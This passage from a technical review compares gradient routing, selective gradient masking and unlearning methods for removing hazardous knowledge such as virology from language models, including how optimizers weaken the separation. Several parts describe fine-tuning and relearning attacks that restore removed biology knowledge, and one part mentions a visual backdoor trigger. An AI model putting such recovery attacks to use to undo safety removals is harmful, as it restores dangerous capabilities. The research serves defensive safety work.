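The fourth measure tests for such traces directly. Researchers freeze the model, run labeled examples through it and record the activations at some layer. They then train a new classifier, often called a probe, to predict the unwanted attribute from those activations, and test it on examples it hasn't seen. If job applicants fall evenly into two groups, guessing would give 50% accuracy, so a probe that reaches 90% shows that the activations contain a good deal of information about an applicant's group.

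Testing for leakage with a classifier suits protected attributes, which a model may encode without stating. The classifier has to be new, because adversarial feature removal trains the network to defeat one particular classifier, and a different one may still detect the attribute.

Probes can overstate or understate leakage. A powerful probe may predict an applicant's race from postal codes and school names that the model legitimately represents, even if the model itself never infers race. A failed probe shows only that one kind of classifier, with limited data, found nothing at one layer. Probes are also hard to apply to skills, because a researcher can't label each input with "can write malware".

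### Four senses of stability

A separation that leaks little when training ends may still not last, and researchers use "stable" for several different properties.

One is that training converges without collapse. The losses settle, and no module goes dead or takes over all the work. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) shows how little this guarantees. It trains gates that should be near 1 on wanted text and near 0 on unwanted text. The penalty on wanted text is squared, so its pull fades as a gate approaches 1, while the penalty on unwanted text pulls toward 0 with constant strength. Both penalties train the same router. In a simplified version with a single gate w, the total penalty is

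(1 − w)² + k·w

where k is the strength of the pull toward 0. The minimum is at w = 1 − k/2, so a k of 0.36 leaves the gate at 0.82. The paper's gates on wanted text came to rest between 0.79 and 0.85. Training had settled, but not at the intended separation.

Stability can also mean that results vary little across random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data, and across settings such as the learning rate. *BLADE* (2026) tests its unlearning method with five seeds on questions about fictional authors. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines forgetting with retained ability, the method scored 0.970 with a spread of 0.002 in one test, while a rival scored 0.308 with a spread of 0.109. Although its results were reproducible, the method did not hold up when the researchers later fine-tuned the model on the material it was supposed to forget. This is weaker evidence against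 the method than it may seem, because some of the recovery may have been fresh learning.

Stability can also mean that the separation persists as training continues with the barrier still in place. Testing this requires measuring leakage throughout the run, since a single measurement at the end can't show a trend. Suppose that, under the monitor that misses "indeed", the model gradually settled on that word in every run. Training would converge and every seed would give the same result, but the kept parameters would learn the habit.

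In the most demanding sense, stability means that the separation survives fine-tuning after the barrier is gone, when somebody else may choose the data. Relearning tests can measure this too, but here it doesn't matter whether the model recovers old knowledge or learns it anew. Even a perfectly filtered model would eventually fail if fine-tuned on enough hazardous text, so the tests should measure how much fine-tuning it takes.

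With many unlearning methods, a little further training brings back some of the removed knowledge. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) compares several methods on a test where random guessing scores 0.35. Most methods brought accuracy below 0.4. After one pass of training on similar but distinct material, most were above 0.45, and after five passes they were around 0.5. The paper's own method stayed below 0.4.

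*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), which introduced K-FADE, found that none of the methods it tested withstood fine-tuning attacks. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to restore the original hazardous-biology scores of models unlearned with older methods. K-FADE resisted Wikipedia text best but failed against documents on related subjects. The paper suggests storing the change that unlearning made to the parameters and adding it again after each round of fine-tuning, which takes little compute. A company could do this when it fine-tunes models on its own servers, but it can't make others do so once it has published the parameters.

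## Why a small coefficient differs from zero

Under plain gradient descent, multiplying an unwanted gradient by 0.01 is almost as good as blocking it, because each step is proportional to the gradient. But developers train most large networks with Adam or a similar optimizer, which rescales each parameter's gradient before taking the step. On some kept parameters, this rescaling almost completely cancels the coefficient.

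### How Adam computes a step

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced an optimizer that maintains two running averages for every parameter. If g is the parameter's current gradient, each step computes

m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g

v ← 0.999·v + 0.001·g²

θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + ε)

The first average, m, covers roughly the last 10 gradients. The second, v, covers the squares of roughly the last 1,000, so √v is the typical size of the parameter's gradient. The constant ε prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba recommend 0.00000001 for ε and 0.001 for the learning rate η. The formulas above leave out a correction that Adam applies early in training because both averages start at zero.

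If a developer multiplies every gradient by c, m and √v also scale by c, so the step stays the same. Kingma and Ba count this as an advantage because the developer doesn't need a new learning rate whenever the scale of the loss changes. *Unit Scaling* (2023), a paper on training with low-precision numbers, states that for this to hold, the multiplier must be positive and constant over time, and ε must be 0. The multiplier can therefore be small, such as 0.01, but not 0.

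### Three cases

Suppose training runs for 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. Unwanted examples appear on 10% of the steps, spread evenly, and each produces a gradient of 1 on some kept parameter before scaling by the coefficient c. How far do these examples move the parameter?

Under plain gradient descent with coefficient c, each of the 1,000 unwanted steps moves the parameter by 0.001·c, for a total of c. A coefficient of 0.01 therefore moves it by 0.01 in total.

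Now take Adam, and a parameter that only the unwanted examples use. Its gradient is c on a tenth of the steps and 0 on the rest, so m averages 0.1·c and v averages 0.1·c². The average step is

0.001 · 0.1·c / (√0.1 · c) ≈ 0.00032

The coefficient c cancels, so the parameter moves by about 3.2 over 10,000 steps whether c is 1 or 0.01. If c is exactly 0, m is 0 and the parameter does not move.

The third case is Adam on a parameter that wanted examples also train heavily, with gradients of size 1 on the other 90% of steps. Then v is about 0.9 + 0.1·c², so a small c barely affects it. The unwanted examples move the parameter by 1,000 · 0.001 · c / √v, which is about 0.01 for a coefficient of 0.01, so the displacement is again roughly proportional to the coefficient.

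| Displacement due to unwanted examples | c = 1 | c = 0.01 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Adam, parameter used only by unwanted examples | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Adam, parameter used mostly by wanted examples | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

The 3.2 is higher than plain gradient descent's 1 because Adam enlarges rare gradients. A parameter that is idle 90% of the time has a small √v, so its occasional gradients cause larger steps. This is often useful. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) finds that plain gradient descent makes less progress than Adam on rare classes, even in a simple linear model. Hazardous text is also rare, so Adam can enlarge its gradients too.

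These figures assume that the unwanted gradients all have the same sign and never shrink. In real training they shrink as the network learns the lesson, so the parameter would stop well short of 3.2 if the lesson needed less. But with c = 0.01, Adam still learns the lesson on this parameter about as fast as with no protection. The figures also leave out weight decay and assume a constant coefficient. If the coefficient changes during training, the running averages mix old and new values and the cancellation is only partial.

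*Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) derives the same split for networks that learn several tasks at once. These networks have a shared trunk and a separate output branch, or head, for each task. The paper shows that under Adam, a constant weight on a task's loss cancels in that task's head when the trunk is frozen, but not in the trunk. In the paper's test on a toy network with two heads, multiplying one head's loss by 10 made that head's first updates ten times larger under gradient descent but didn't change them under Adam.

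### Between the extremes

Most kept parameters lie somewhere between the second and third cases. If w is the average squared gradient from wanted examples, the displacement in the running example is

c / √(w + 0.1·c²)

The coefficient works as intended while w is much larger than 0.1·c². For c = 0.01, w equals 0.1·c² when the typical wanted gradient is about 0.003, or 0.3% of the unwanted one. The displacement is then 2.2, and for smaller wanted gradients the coefficient has very little effect. Lowering c to 0.001 reduces this threshold to 0.0003, so a smaller coefficient protects more of the parameters, but it never protects parameters that wanted examples don't use.

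Unwanted knowledge would probably be stored in parameters that get almost no gradient from other data. One example is a neuron that responds only to virology text. Another is the input vector of a technical term that appears only in hazardous documents, provided the model uses separate vectors for reading and predicting tokens.

A small enough coefficient does reduce the movement under Adam, but only because of the constant ε, which was not chosen for this purpose. Gradients on single parameters are usually far below 1. For example, a gradient of total length 1 spread evenly over 100 million parameters has entries of 0.0001. With unwanted gradients of that size and c = 0.01, the displacement in the second case is still 3.1. At c = 0.0001, the scaled gradients are no larger than ε, and the displacement falls to about 0.8.

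Adam also changes the earlier comparison between a weak coefficient and a detector that misses some examples. Under plain gradient descent, a hard mask with 80% recall and a coefficient of 0.2 on every unwanted example both give a displacement of 0.2. Under Adam, on a parameter that only unwanted examples use, the coefficient gives a displacement of 3.2. The mask gives about 1.4, because unwanted gradients get through on 2% of steps and v averages 0.02. Blocking gradients at random therefore reduces the movement more than shrinking every one, but the movement is proportional to the square root of the share that gets through rather than to the share itself.

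The same arithmetic applies to GRAM, where restricted text updates the kept parameters with a set probability. Roland and colleagues used a probability of 0.3 for children's stories. At that setting, a kept parameter updated only by restricted text would move about 55% as far as in ordinary training, rather than 30%.

A developer who wants a coefficient of 0.01 could scale the step instead of the gradient. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) does this by giving each task its own Adam optimizer and scaling the learning rate. It notes that scaling the gradients would be ineffective with separate optimizers, because Adam would divide the scaling out. With separate optimizers, every parameter falls under the second case, including those in the shared trunk. Elich and colleagues also saw this in their toy network.

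### Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer, may spread the problem further. *Isotropic Curvature Model for Understanding Deep Learning Optimization* (2025) reports mounting evidence that Muon is becoming the usual choice for training language models in industry. Muon splits the gradient of a whole weight matrix into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and sets every nonzero strength to 1.

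Suppose the gradient of a two-by-two weight matrix has 1 in the top-left entry from wanted examples, 0.01 in the bottom-right entry from unwanted examples scaled by a coefficient of 0.01, and 0 elsewhere. Its singular values are 1 and 0.01. Muon sets both to 1, so the unwanted examples contribute as much to the update as the wanted ones. With a coefficient of 0, the second singular value is 0, and Muon leaves it at 0.

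*Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) criticizes this flattening for a different reason: weak directions are often noise and can end up with as much weight as strong ones. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) finds a benefit, since Muon learns rare classes better than Adam does. Neither paper studies unwanted data, so it is a guess that Muon would weaken soft separation in practice. Unwanted gradients usually share directions with wanted ones at least partly, and where they do, the coefficient should still have some effect.

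### Masks and the optimizer's memory

An exact zero has to be applied before the gradient enters the optimizer's state. Shilov and colleagues set the flagged gradients on kept parameters to zero before the optimizer step, so those gradients never enter m or v. A gradient has only a tenth of its effect through m on the step where it arrives, and the rest over the following steps. If a developer let the flagged gradients in and only cancelled the kept parameters' update on that step, about 90% of that effect would still reach those parameters if the following steps were unmasked.

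*ANCORA* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, describes this aftereffect in a setting where about 97% of groups of attempts give no gradient. AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, keeps moving the model in the direction of the last informative gradient for around 10 steps.

Weight decay can also move a parameter whose gradient is zero, because it shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, encountered this problem when they adapted an NVIDIA language model to Indian languages. They added 32,000 tokens to its vocabulary and tried to train only the new tokens' vectors by setting the old vectors' gradients to zero. Over 8,000 steps, weight decay moved the old vectors by about 4%. The model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 71.5% before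 this stage to 34% after it. Raj and colleagues now save the old vectors before each step and restore them afterward.

This drift carries no information about the unwanted examples, so it isn't leakage, but it can still damage the kept parameters if some batches contain only flagged data. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the weight decay of 0.1 that Shilov and colleagues use, 1,000 such steps would shrink the kept parameters by about 10%, not counting anything the wanted batches restored. Roland and colleagues give each set of parameters its own AdamW optimizer, which makes it easy to skip the kept set's step on those batches.

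### GRAFT's correction

GRAFT, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, uses coefficients of 0 and 2, and Adam would change the effect of both. If a removable neuron is used only in flagged attempts, Adam would cancel the 2 just as it cancels 0.01. On the kept neurons, the zeros would lower v and enlarge the steps from the remaining attempts. If half the attempts were flagged and all gradients had the same typical size, v would halve and the remaining steps would grow by about 41%. They would grow further if the model cheated more often.

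Ward and colleagues therefore compute two gradients for each set of neurons. The routed gradient, with its coefficients of 0, 1 and 2, goes into m. An unrouted gradient, with every coefficient set to 1, goes into v:

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g_routed

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g_unrouted²

Here β₁ and β₂ are the decay rates, 0.9 and 0.999 in Kingma and Ba's version. The coefficients now scale how far parameters move again. In the running example, a removable parameter that only flagged attempts use would move by 3.2 with a coefficient of 1 and by 6.3 with a coefficient of 2. A kept parameter with a coefficient of 0.01 would move by 0.03.

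The doubling makes up for blocking the kept set, so that the model doesn't learn flagged behavior more slowly than the rest. Ward and colleagues note that a factor of 2 is right only if the kept and removable sets are the same size. A smaller removable set would presumably need a larger factor.

The drawback of the correction is that flagged attempts now affect the step size on the kept neurons. Suppose flagged gradients occur on 10% of steps and are three times as large as the wanted ones. Counting them raises v from 0.9 to 1.8, which shrinks the kept parameter's steps by about 30%. Flagged attempts still don't determine the direction in which a kept parameter moves, but they change its speed by an amount that differs between parameters. This mild influence is probably worth accepting to get coefficients that work.

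### Other routes past an exact zero

Gradient clipping can also let flagged examples affect the kept parameters. To prevent sudden jumps, most training code scales down the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit. Ward and colleagues use a limit of 1.0 for their smallest model and 0.2 for one with 8 billion parameters. Suppose the limit is 1.0 and applies to the kept and removable parameters jointly. In one batch, wanted examples give the kept part a gradient of length 0.6, and a flagged example gives the removable part one of length 3. The combined length is about 3.06, so clipping multiplies both gradients by about 0.33, and the kept part's gradient drops to about 0.2. Adam can't cancel this factor because it varies from batch to batch. Clipping the two parts separately avoids the problem.

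In reinforcement learning, flagged attempts can also affect the kept neurons through the average reward for a prompt. In the environment that rewards words like "actually", a correct answer earns 1.0 and each such word adds 0.1. If two of four attempts are correct and plain, and the other two are correct with one "actually" each, the average reward is 1.05. The plain answers are then below average, so training would push the kept neurons away from them, even with the flagged attempts masked. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the average, so the baseline is 1.0 and the plain answers are neither encouraged nor discouraged. But if only one attempt in a group is unflagged, the baseline equals its own reward, and the model learns nothing from it, however good it was.

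Normalization layers keep the values inside a network within a stable range, and most contain a few trainable scaling parameters. Shilov and colleagues count these as joint parameters, which both wanted and flagged examples update and which stay in the model after ablation. Strictly speaking, flagged examples therefore update a small part of the kept model with a coefficient of 1. These parameters are a tiny fraction of the total and can only stretch or shift values that other parameters compute, so they are unlikely to store many facts, but they could make an existing feature stronger or weaker. Batch normalization, common in image networks, links flagged and wanted examples more directly because it rescales each example using averages over the whole batch, including the flagged examples.

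The last route is the forward pass, through which b already influenced a in the toy model. The effect can become large if training continues. Suppose flagged examples hold b at −1. Training on the wanted example, with input 1 and answer 3, then raises a to 4, so that a − 1 = 3. After b is ablated, the model outputs 4 instead of 3.

The remedy, as before, is to train the kept part on its own some of the time. Shilov and colleagues did so on a quarter of the English stories in their bilingual experiment with perfect flags. Roland and colleagues leave their modules off by default on general text, so the kept part already trains alone there. They switch a module on at random for half of the general batches in the children's story experiment and a fifth in the experiment on technical subjects, so the kept part learns to work with or without a module. Setting this share too high made the model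 worse at both general and restricted text. Ward and colleagues run extra training in which only the kept neurons are active. Without it, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of their six small environments.

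## Fixed partitions in pretraining: gradient routing and selective gradient masking

In a fixed partition, developers choose before training which parameters they will delete afterward, and they stop flagged examples from updating the rest. Researchers have tried this on networks trained from scratch on handwritten digits, children's stories, Wikipedia and scientific papers. The digit experiments show most clearly that multiplying a gradient by zero does not always keep information out of the parameters it would have updated.

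### A digit encoder in two halves

Cloud and colleagues started with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers, called the encoding, and rebuilds the input from that list. Their encoding of a handwritten digit had 32 numbers. They wanted the first 16 to describe the digits 0 to 4 and the last 16 to describe 5 to 9. They therefore put a stop-gradient on the last 16 numbers for images of 0 to 4, and on the first 16 for images of 5 to 9. A single decoder took all 32 numbers as input and learned to rebuild every digit.

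To test the split, they trained another decoder that received only the last 16 numbers and had no influence on them. It rebuilt the digits 5 to 9 with an average error of 0.08 per pixel. On 0 to 4, its error was 0.32, and its output was nearly the same whichever digit it was given.

This clean result depended on an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the encoding to the loss and so penalizes every nonzero value. Cloud and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on 5 to 9 alone, without gradient routing or an L1 penalty. A new decoder could still rebuild 0 to 4 from its encoding with an error of 0.08, even though no gradient from those digits had reached the encoder. Presumably a network that can represent the strokes in an 8 or a 9 can also represent a 0 or a 3. Adding an L1 penalty, which pushes the network to drop information it doesn't need for 5 to 9, raised the error on 0 to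 4 to 0.27.

| Training | Error on 0–4 (unwanted) | Error on 5–9 (wanted) |
|---|---|---|
| Routing with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing, no penalties, one main decoder per group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Training on 5–9 only, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Training on 5–9 only, with an L1 penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing of 5–9 only, stronger L1 penalty on the last 16 numbers | 0.23 | 0.13 |

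Routing without penalties failed in two ways. With one main decoder, the last 16 numbers were useless for both groups of digits. With a separate main decoder for each group, they worked almost equally well for both.

The last row of the table is a soft version of the experiment. Images of 0 to 4 update the whole encoding with a coefficient of 1, and only the stronger penalty discourages the network from using the last 16 numbers to encode them. The split remains but is weaker than in the hard version, and the wanted digits are also reconstructed less accurately.

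Cloud and colleagues found similar numbers for most other groupings of the digits, and also achieved a ten-way split with one part per digit, although the rebuilt images showed the contrast less clearly. They also successfully split the internal values of a 100-class image classifier, but the classifier became much less accurate, apparently because of the routing and not the penalty.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

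For language models, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. They add neurons to some layers of an untrained network, direct the learning from chosen words to those neurons during training, and then delete the added neurons. In their main test, they used a 28-million-parameter transformer and 400,000 simple children's stories. The unwanted stories, about a fifth of the total, were those that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They added 64 neurons to each of the five lowest layers.

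The routing step uses the word weights described earlier. In an unwanted story, the extra neurons always learn at the full rate, while the original neurons in the same layers learn at a negative rate on a word like "tree". The masks don't cover the layers above.

After deleting the extra neurons, Cloud and colleagues retrained the network on 64 wanted stories, usually for no more than two steps. They also trained a control network with the same extra neurons and small L1 penalty but no routing. Deleting the control's extra neurons made almost no difference, so the routing must have caused the routed network's loss of ability on forest stories.

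Expand, Route, Ablate had no clear advantage when every forest story was flagged. When Cloud and colleagues retrained each model on 64 forest stories, the filtered model resisted retraining best. RMU, the unlearning method mentioned earlier, produced the highest loss at first, but retraining undid most of it. After they corrected for the general damage caused by Expand, Route, Ablate, it resisted retraining about as well as RMU. It beat filtering only when some forest stories were not flagged. It also made the model worse at ordinary stories, and this damage grew as they routed more text.

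In one text sample, an ablated model continued a story about a girl named Lily with "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". The missing word is probably "tree". The kept parameters seem to have learned both where the word belongs and not to produce it, which looks more like suppression than removal.

Cloud and colleagues had the same worry, and compared the ablated model with a filtered one word by word. In forest stories, the ablated model's loss was higher than the filtered model's on words they had not routed and lower on words they had. Pure suppression should have produced the opposite pattern, so ablation seems to have removed something beyond the routed words. They call these measurements preliminary.

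### Virology in a larger model

Cloud and colleagues then applied the same procedure to a model with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text plus some papers on hazardous biology. They routed the 20 chosen tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "PCR", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

Deleting the 80 neurons per layer raised the loss by 1.69 on the biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at that point the ablation had harmed general ability at least as much as virology knowledge. Cloud and colleagues then retrained the model for 32 steps on web text, followed by 20 steps on two of the biology papers to see whether the knowledge came back. The loss ended up 0.18 above its level before ablation on the biology papers and 0.03 above on web text.

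That difference is evidence of selective removal, and excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation hardly reduced it. But the difference is modest, and the experiment has no filtered model of the same size to show how large it could have been.

Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the choice of data, neurons and mask weights, which makes it hard to balance removal against general performance. They report no sweep of mask weights. The forest experiment used weights down to −0.75 and the virology experiment used weights of practically zero, but the models, the data and the share of routed text also differed, so we can learn little about the effect of the weights by comparing the two.

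### Which parameters selective gradient masking protects

Shilov and colleagues changed where the mask acts and how much of the network it covers. In every transformer block, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 neurons, depending on the model. The removable parameters are that head's weights, the weights into and out of those neurons, and the neurons' biases. The rest of the block stays, including the biases added to its output, and the token embeddings also stay by default.

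Training text falls into three groups. Flagged text updates only the removable parameters. Uncertain text updates all parameters as usual. For text known to be harmless, the code switches off the removable parameters in the forward pass, so the text updates only the kept parameters.

Masking parameter gradients avoids both problems with activation masks described earlier, the gap in the down-projection and the distorted gradients. The distortion can reverse an update. Suppose a removable neuron in an early block affects the output directly through the skip path, with a weight of 1, and also through a kept neuron in a later block, with a weight of −3. Raising the removable neuron's value by 1 then changes the output by −2. A mask on the later neuron's activation removes the second route from the backward pass, so the computed gradient is +1 and the removable neuron's update goes in the wrong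 direction. With a mask on parameter gradients, the backward pass still computes −2, and the mask discards only the updates to the kept weights.

When Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, the version with masked activations finished training with roughly the same losses that a model with simple filtering had reached a fifth of the way through its training.

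### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

In the first full test of selective gradient masking, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and machine translations of the same stories into Spanish. Because they knew the language of every story, they could leave any chosen share of the Spanish ones unflagged.

At every error rate tested, selective gradient masking removed more Spanish and preserved more English than Cloud and colleagues' activation masks. It also removed more Spanish than filtering did whenever some Spanish text was unflagged. With 1% of the Spanish unflagged, its Spanish loss almost matched that of a perfectly filtered model. Its English was somewhat worse, at about the level the imperfectly filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

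They also varied how much English was mistakenly flagged. The method's advantage over filtering in removing Spanish was largest at recall between about 40% and 80%. At perfect recall, filtering removed Spanish just as well and harmed English less.

Leakage, measured in equivalent Spanish tokens as described earlier, was between 0.005 and 0.02 for the 64-million-parameter model with up to 40% of the Spanish unflagged. At 40%, about 287 million Spanish tokens are unflagged, so a leakage of 0.02 would mean that the ablated model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 5.7 million Spanish tokens. Those 5.7 million tokens are a small share of the unflagged text but amount to thousands of stories.

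Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If the trend continued, the method would suit large models. Shilov and colleagues contrast this trend with data poisoning, where the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stays about the same as models grow.

Other things changed along with size, however. The larger models trained for more steps, which gave the removable part longer to specialize. That part also stayed at 64 neurons per block, so its share of the neurons fell from an eighth to about 3%. The embeddings may matter more, since Spanish text could update them freely in this experiment. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, they make up about 83% of the smallest model's parameters but only 40% of the largest one's. Leakage may have fallen partly because a smaller share of the network was unprotected.

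### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second test used a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology articles (3.7% of the tokens) as the unwanted material. Wikipedia's topic classifier flagged these articles. The flags were imperfect in a realistic way, because articles on medicine or chemistry also contain biology. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science.

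The results are reported as a compute penalty. If an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 40% less compute, the penalty is 40%. A high penalty is therefore good on biology but bad on anything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
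| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% |

On biology, the ablated model did as well as an ordinary model would with 1% of the training compute, compared with 4% or 5% for the filtered models. On related subjects, it lost much less performance than the strictly filtered model but far more than the weakly filtered one. The pattern was the same when the unwanted subject was military history.

The paper gives masking's penalty on general knowledge, relative to an ordinary model, as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The filters have negative penalties because Shilov and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed, so the filtered models were trained on more articles about culture, geography and history in place of those filtered out. On a fixed training budget, masking's penalty relative to filtering is therefore more than 5%.

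In the relearning test described earlier, the RMU model took 50 steps to return to the ordinary model's biology loss. The model with selective gradient masking took 350 steps, or about 92 million tokens of biology. But the strictly filtered model also took 350 steps and the weakly filtered one took 325, so the method was only as robust as filtering.

When compared with filtered models that had equally poor general knowledge, the ablated model again relearned biology about as fast as the weakly filtered one. But its loss dropped faster at the start, which suggests that the ablation had hidden a small part of the biology knowledge without removing it.

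### Relaxing the mask

These experiments come close to testing hardness. Shilov and colleagues trained two variants on Wikipedia that left more of the network open to biology text. One shared the matrices that write each block's results back into the main stream of values. The other shared those matrices and all the attention heads, and masked only the first layer of neurons in each block. The number of removable neurons stayed the same.

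Both variants had better general knowledge than the fully masked model. But at any given level of general knowledge, they retained more biology knowledge than the fully masked model and both filtered models. On this evidence, the hard version is better for a developer who wants only the ablated model.

A developer might also want to use the model before ablation, for instance to give vetted researchers a version with its biology knowledge intact. Full masking works poorly for this because biology text can train only 64 neurons and one attention head per block. The model never learned biology properly, and it had an 85% compute penalty on the subject before ablation.

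Sharing the neurons' output matrices and the embeddings cut that penalty to 30%, with almost no loss on other subjects. After ablation, the relaxed model had an 88% penalty on biology, compared with 99% under full masking. Its biology performance therefore matched that of an ordinary model trained with 12% of the compute, rather than 1%, which means a fair amount of biology knowledge had leaked into the remaining parameters.

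This comparison is less controlled than the first, because the relaxed model also had 256 removable neurons per block instead of 64 and was trained on more text with those neurons switched off. Part of the improvement before ablation probably came from the additional neurons.

### Between zero and one

Roland and colleagues ran a cleaner sweep with GRAM, which has a small module for each restricted subject. They varied p, the probability that restricted text also updates the kept parameters, from 0 (hard separation) to 1 (no separation).

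The sweep trained a model of about 26 million parameters on children's stories, with four story topics as the restricted subjects. The scores below are compute ratios, meaning the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same loss. The last column shows the score on the removed topic after the model is fine-tuned on 128 short passages about it.

| Training | General stories | Topic with its module attached | Removed topic | Removed topic after fine-tuning |
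|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, p = 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, p = 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GRAM, p = 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The filtered model still has a ratio of 0.78 on a topic it never saw because most of what a small model learns about any children's story applies to children's stories in general. Filtering therefore shows how low the score can fall without making the model worse at other stories. The hard version of GRAM scores even lower, probably because it is worse at all stories, as its score of 0.90 on general stories suggests.

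In this experiment, at the fairly soft setting of p = 0.3, the model scores about the same on the removed topic as it does under filtering, and everything else improves. At p = 1, where there is no barrier, a little fine-tuning restores the topic almost completely.

The earlier arithmetic suggested that at p = 0.3 a kept parameter should move between 30% and 55% as far as it does in ordinary training, depending on the optimizer. The score for the removed topic at p = 0.3 is 38% of the way from its value at p = 0 to its value at p = 1. This agreement may be a coincidence, because the score is a ratio of compute rather than a distance between parameters.

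### Modules for real subjects

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. With p = 0.5, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on all measures, but filtering needed five complete training runs to produce the same five combinations of subjects.

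A simpler hard separation did about as well. This method trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each subject, so restricted text can't change the original model's parameters. The add-ons interfered with each other when Roland and colleagues attached several at once, whereas GRAM's modules worked in any combination. A developer who has good labels and wants only one subject at a time may not need gradient routing.

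They also compared models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. On removed subjects, the filtered models fell further behind ordinary models as size increased, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of the filtered models. The gap is probably narrower at small sizes because small models learn little beyond general language, which leaves little specialist knowledge for filtering to remove. Models of 2 billion parameters and above had one run each.

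The 5-billion-parameter run also revealed a practical problem with adding up gradients from several small batches before each step, which training code often does to save memory. If the code chooses which modules to update only after adding everything together, each module's total already includes gradients from text meant for other parts of the network, and these can't be separated afterward.

Roland and colleagues fixed this by running a module on detached copies of its parameters whenever a batch should not update it, so that no gradient reaches the total. In a test with 200 million parameters, the fix raised the score on a subject with its module attached from 0.75 to 1.11, while the removed subjects stayed at about 0.7. This suggests that in GRAM, the mixing mostly limited what the modules learned. In a method that relies on an exact zero, the same shortcut would let flagged gradients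 update the kept parameters.

### Memorized wording

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) addresses a different kind of unwanted learning. Language models memorize passages that occur many times in their training data, which can expose private or copyrighted text. The developer may be happy for the model to learn from such a passage but not want it to be able to recite the text.

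They first tried to remove memorized text from ordinary models by finding and deleting the responsible neurons. One of their two techniques worked well on random strings of tokens, but both did poorly on natural stories, either leaving the story in the model or damaging its general ability. The model apparently stores memorized stories in the same components it uses to write ordinary prose, which is an argument for separating memorization from general ability during training.

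So they tried a hard partition, in which repeated stories updated only one set of neurons and all other stories updated only the rest. Even before any neurons were deleted, the model learned more slowly and ended up clearly worse than an ordinary one, because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorization neurons made it worse still, and the damage grew with longer training. Ghosal and colleagues prove for a simplified linear network that this damage is unavoidable when both sets of neurons take part in the forward pass. The same effect appeared in the toy model, where b's contribution changed what a learned.

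Their alternative is a soft separation. General neurons, 70% of the total in their small experiments, train on all text with a coefficient of 1. The other 30% form a pool, and each passage switches on its own fixed subset of it. Between a passage's appearances, the general neurons train on thousands of other passages, which tend to overwrite its exact wording. The neurons in the passage's subset are switched on less often, so they retain that wording. After training, Ghosal and colleagues delete the whole pool.

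In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. General performance matched or beat that of models trained without the repetition. The experiments did not test whether an attacker could extract the repeated text. The method also needs to recognize repeats of the same passage. It tolerated recognition errors in 10% of cases but worked much less well at 50%.

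Memorization sinks depend on the general neurons forgetting, which is unlikely for a hazardous subject such as virology. Thousands of different papers reinforce the same facts, so the general neurons should learn them like any other common knowledge. Shilov and colleagues' most relaxed variant, with shared attention heads, closely resembles memorization sinks, and it was among the variants that did worse on biology than filtering did.

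### Redirection after training

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) tested that weakness more directly in image classifiers. They corrupted the training data by giving random images wrong labels, swapping the labels of two classes, or adding a small visual trigger to images and labeling them all as one class. The random errors have nothing in common, while the triggered images share a single pattern. They then varied recall, the share of corrupted images the developer knows about, from 10% to 100%.

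One of the methods they tested was example-tied dropout, an earlier technique for image models that works much like memorization sinks. It removed the random errors well but failed on the trigger, because a pattern that many images share ends up in the neurons trained on all images.

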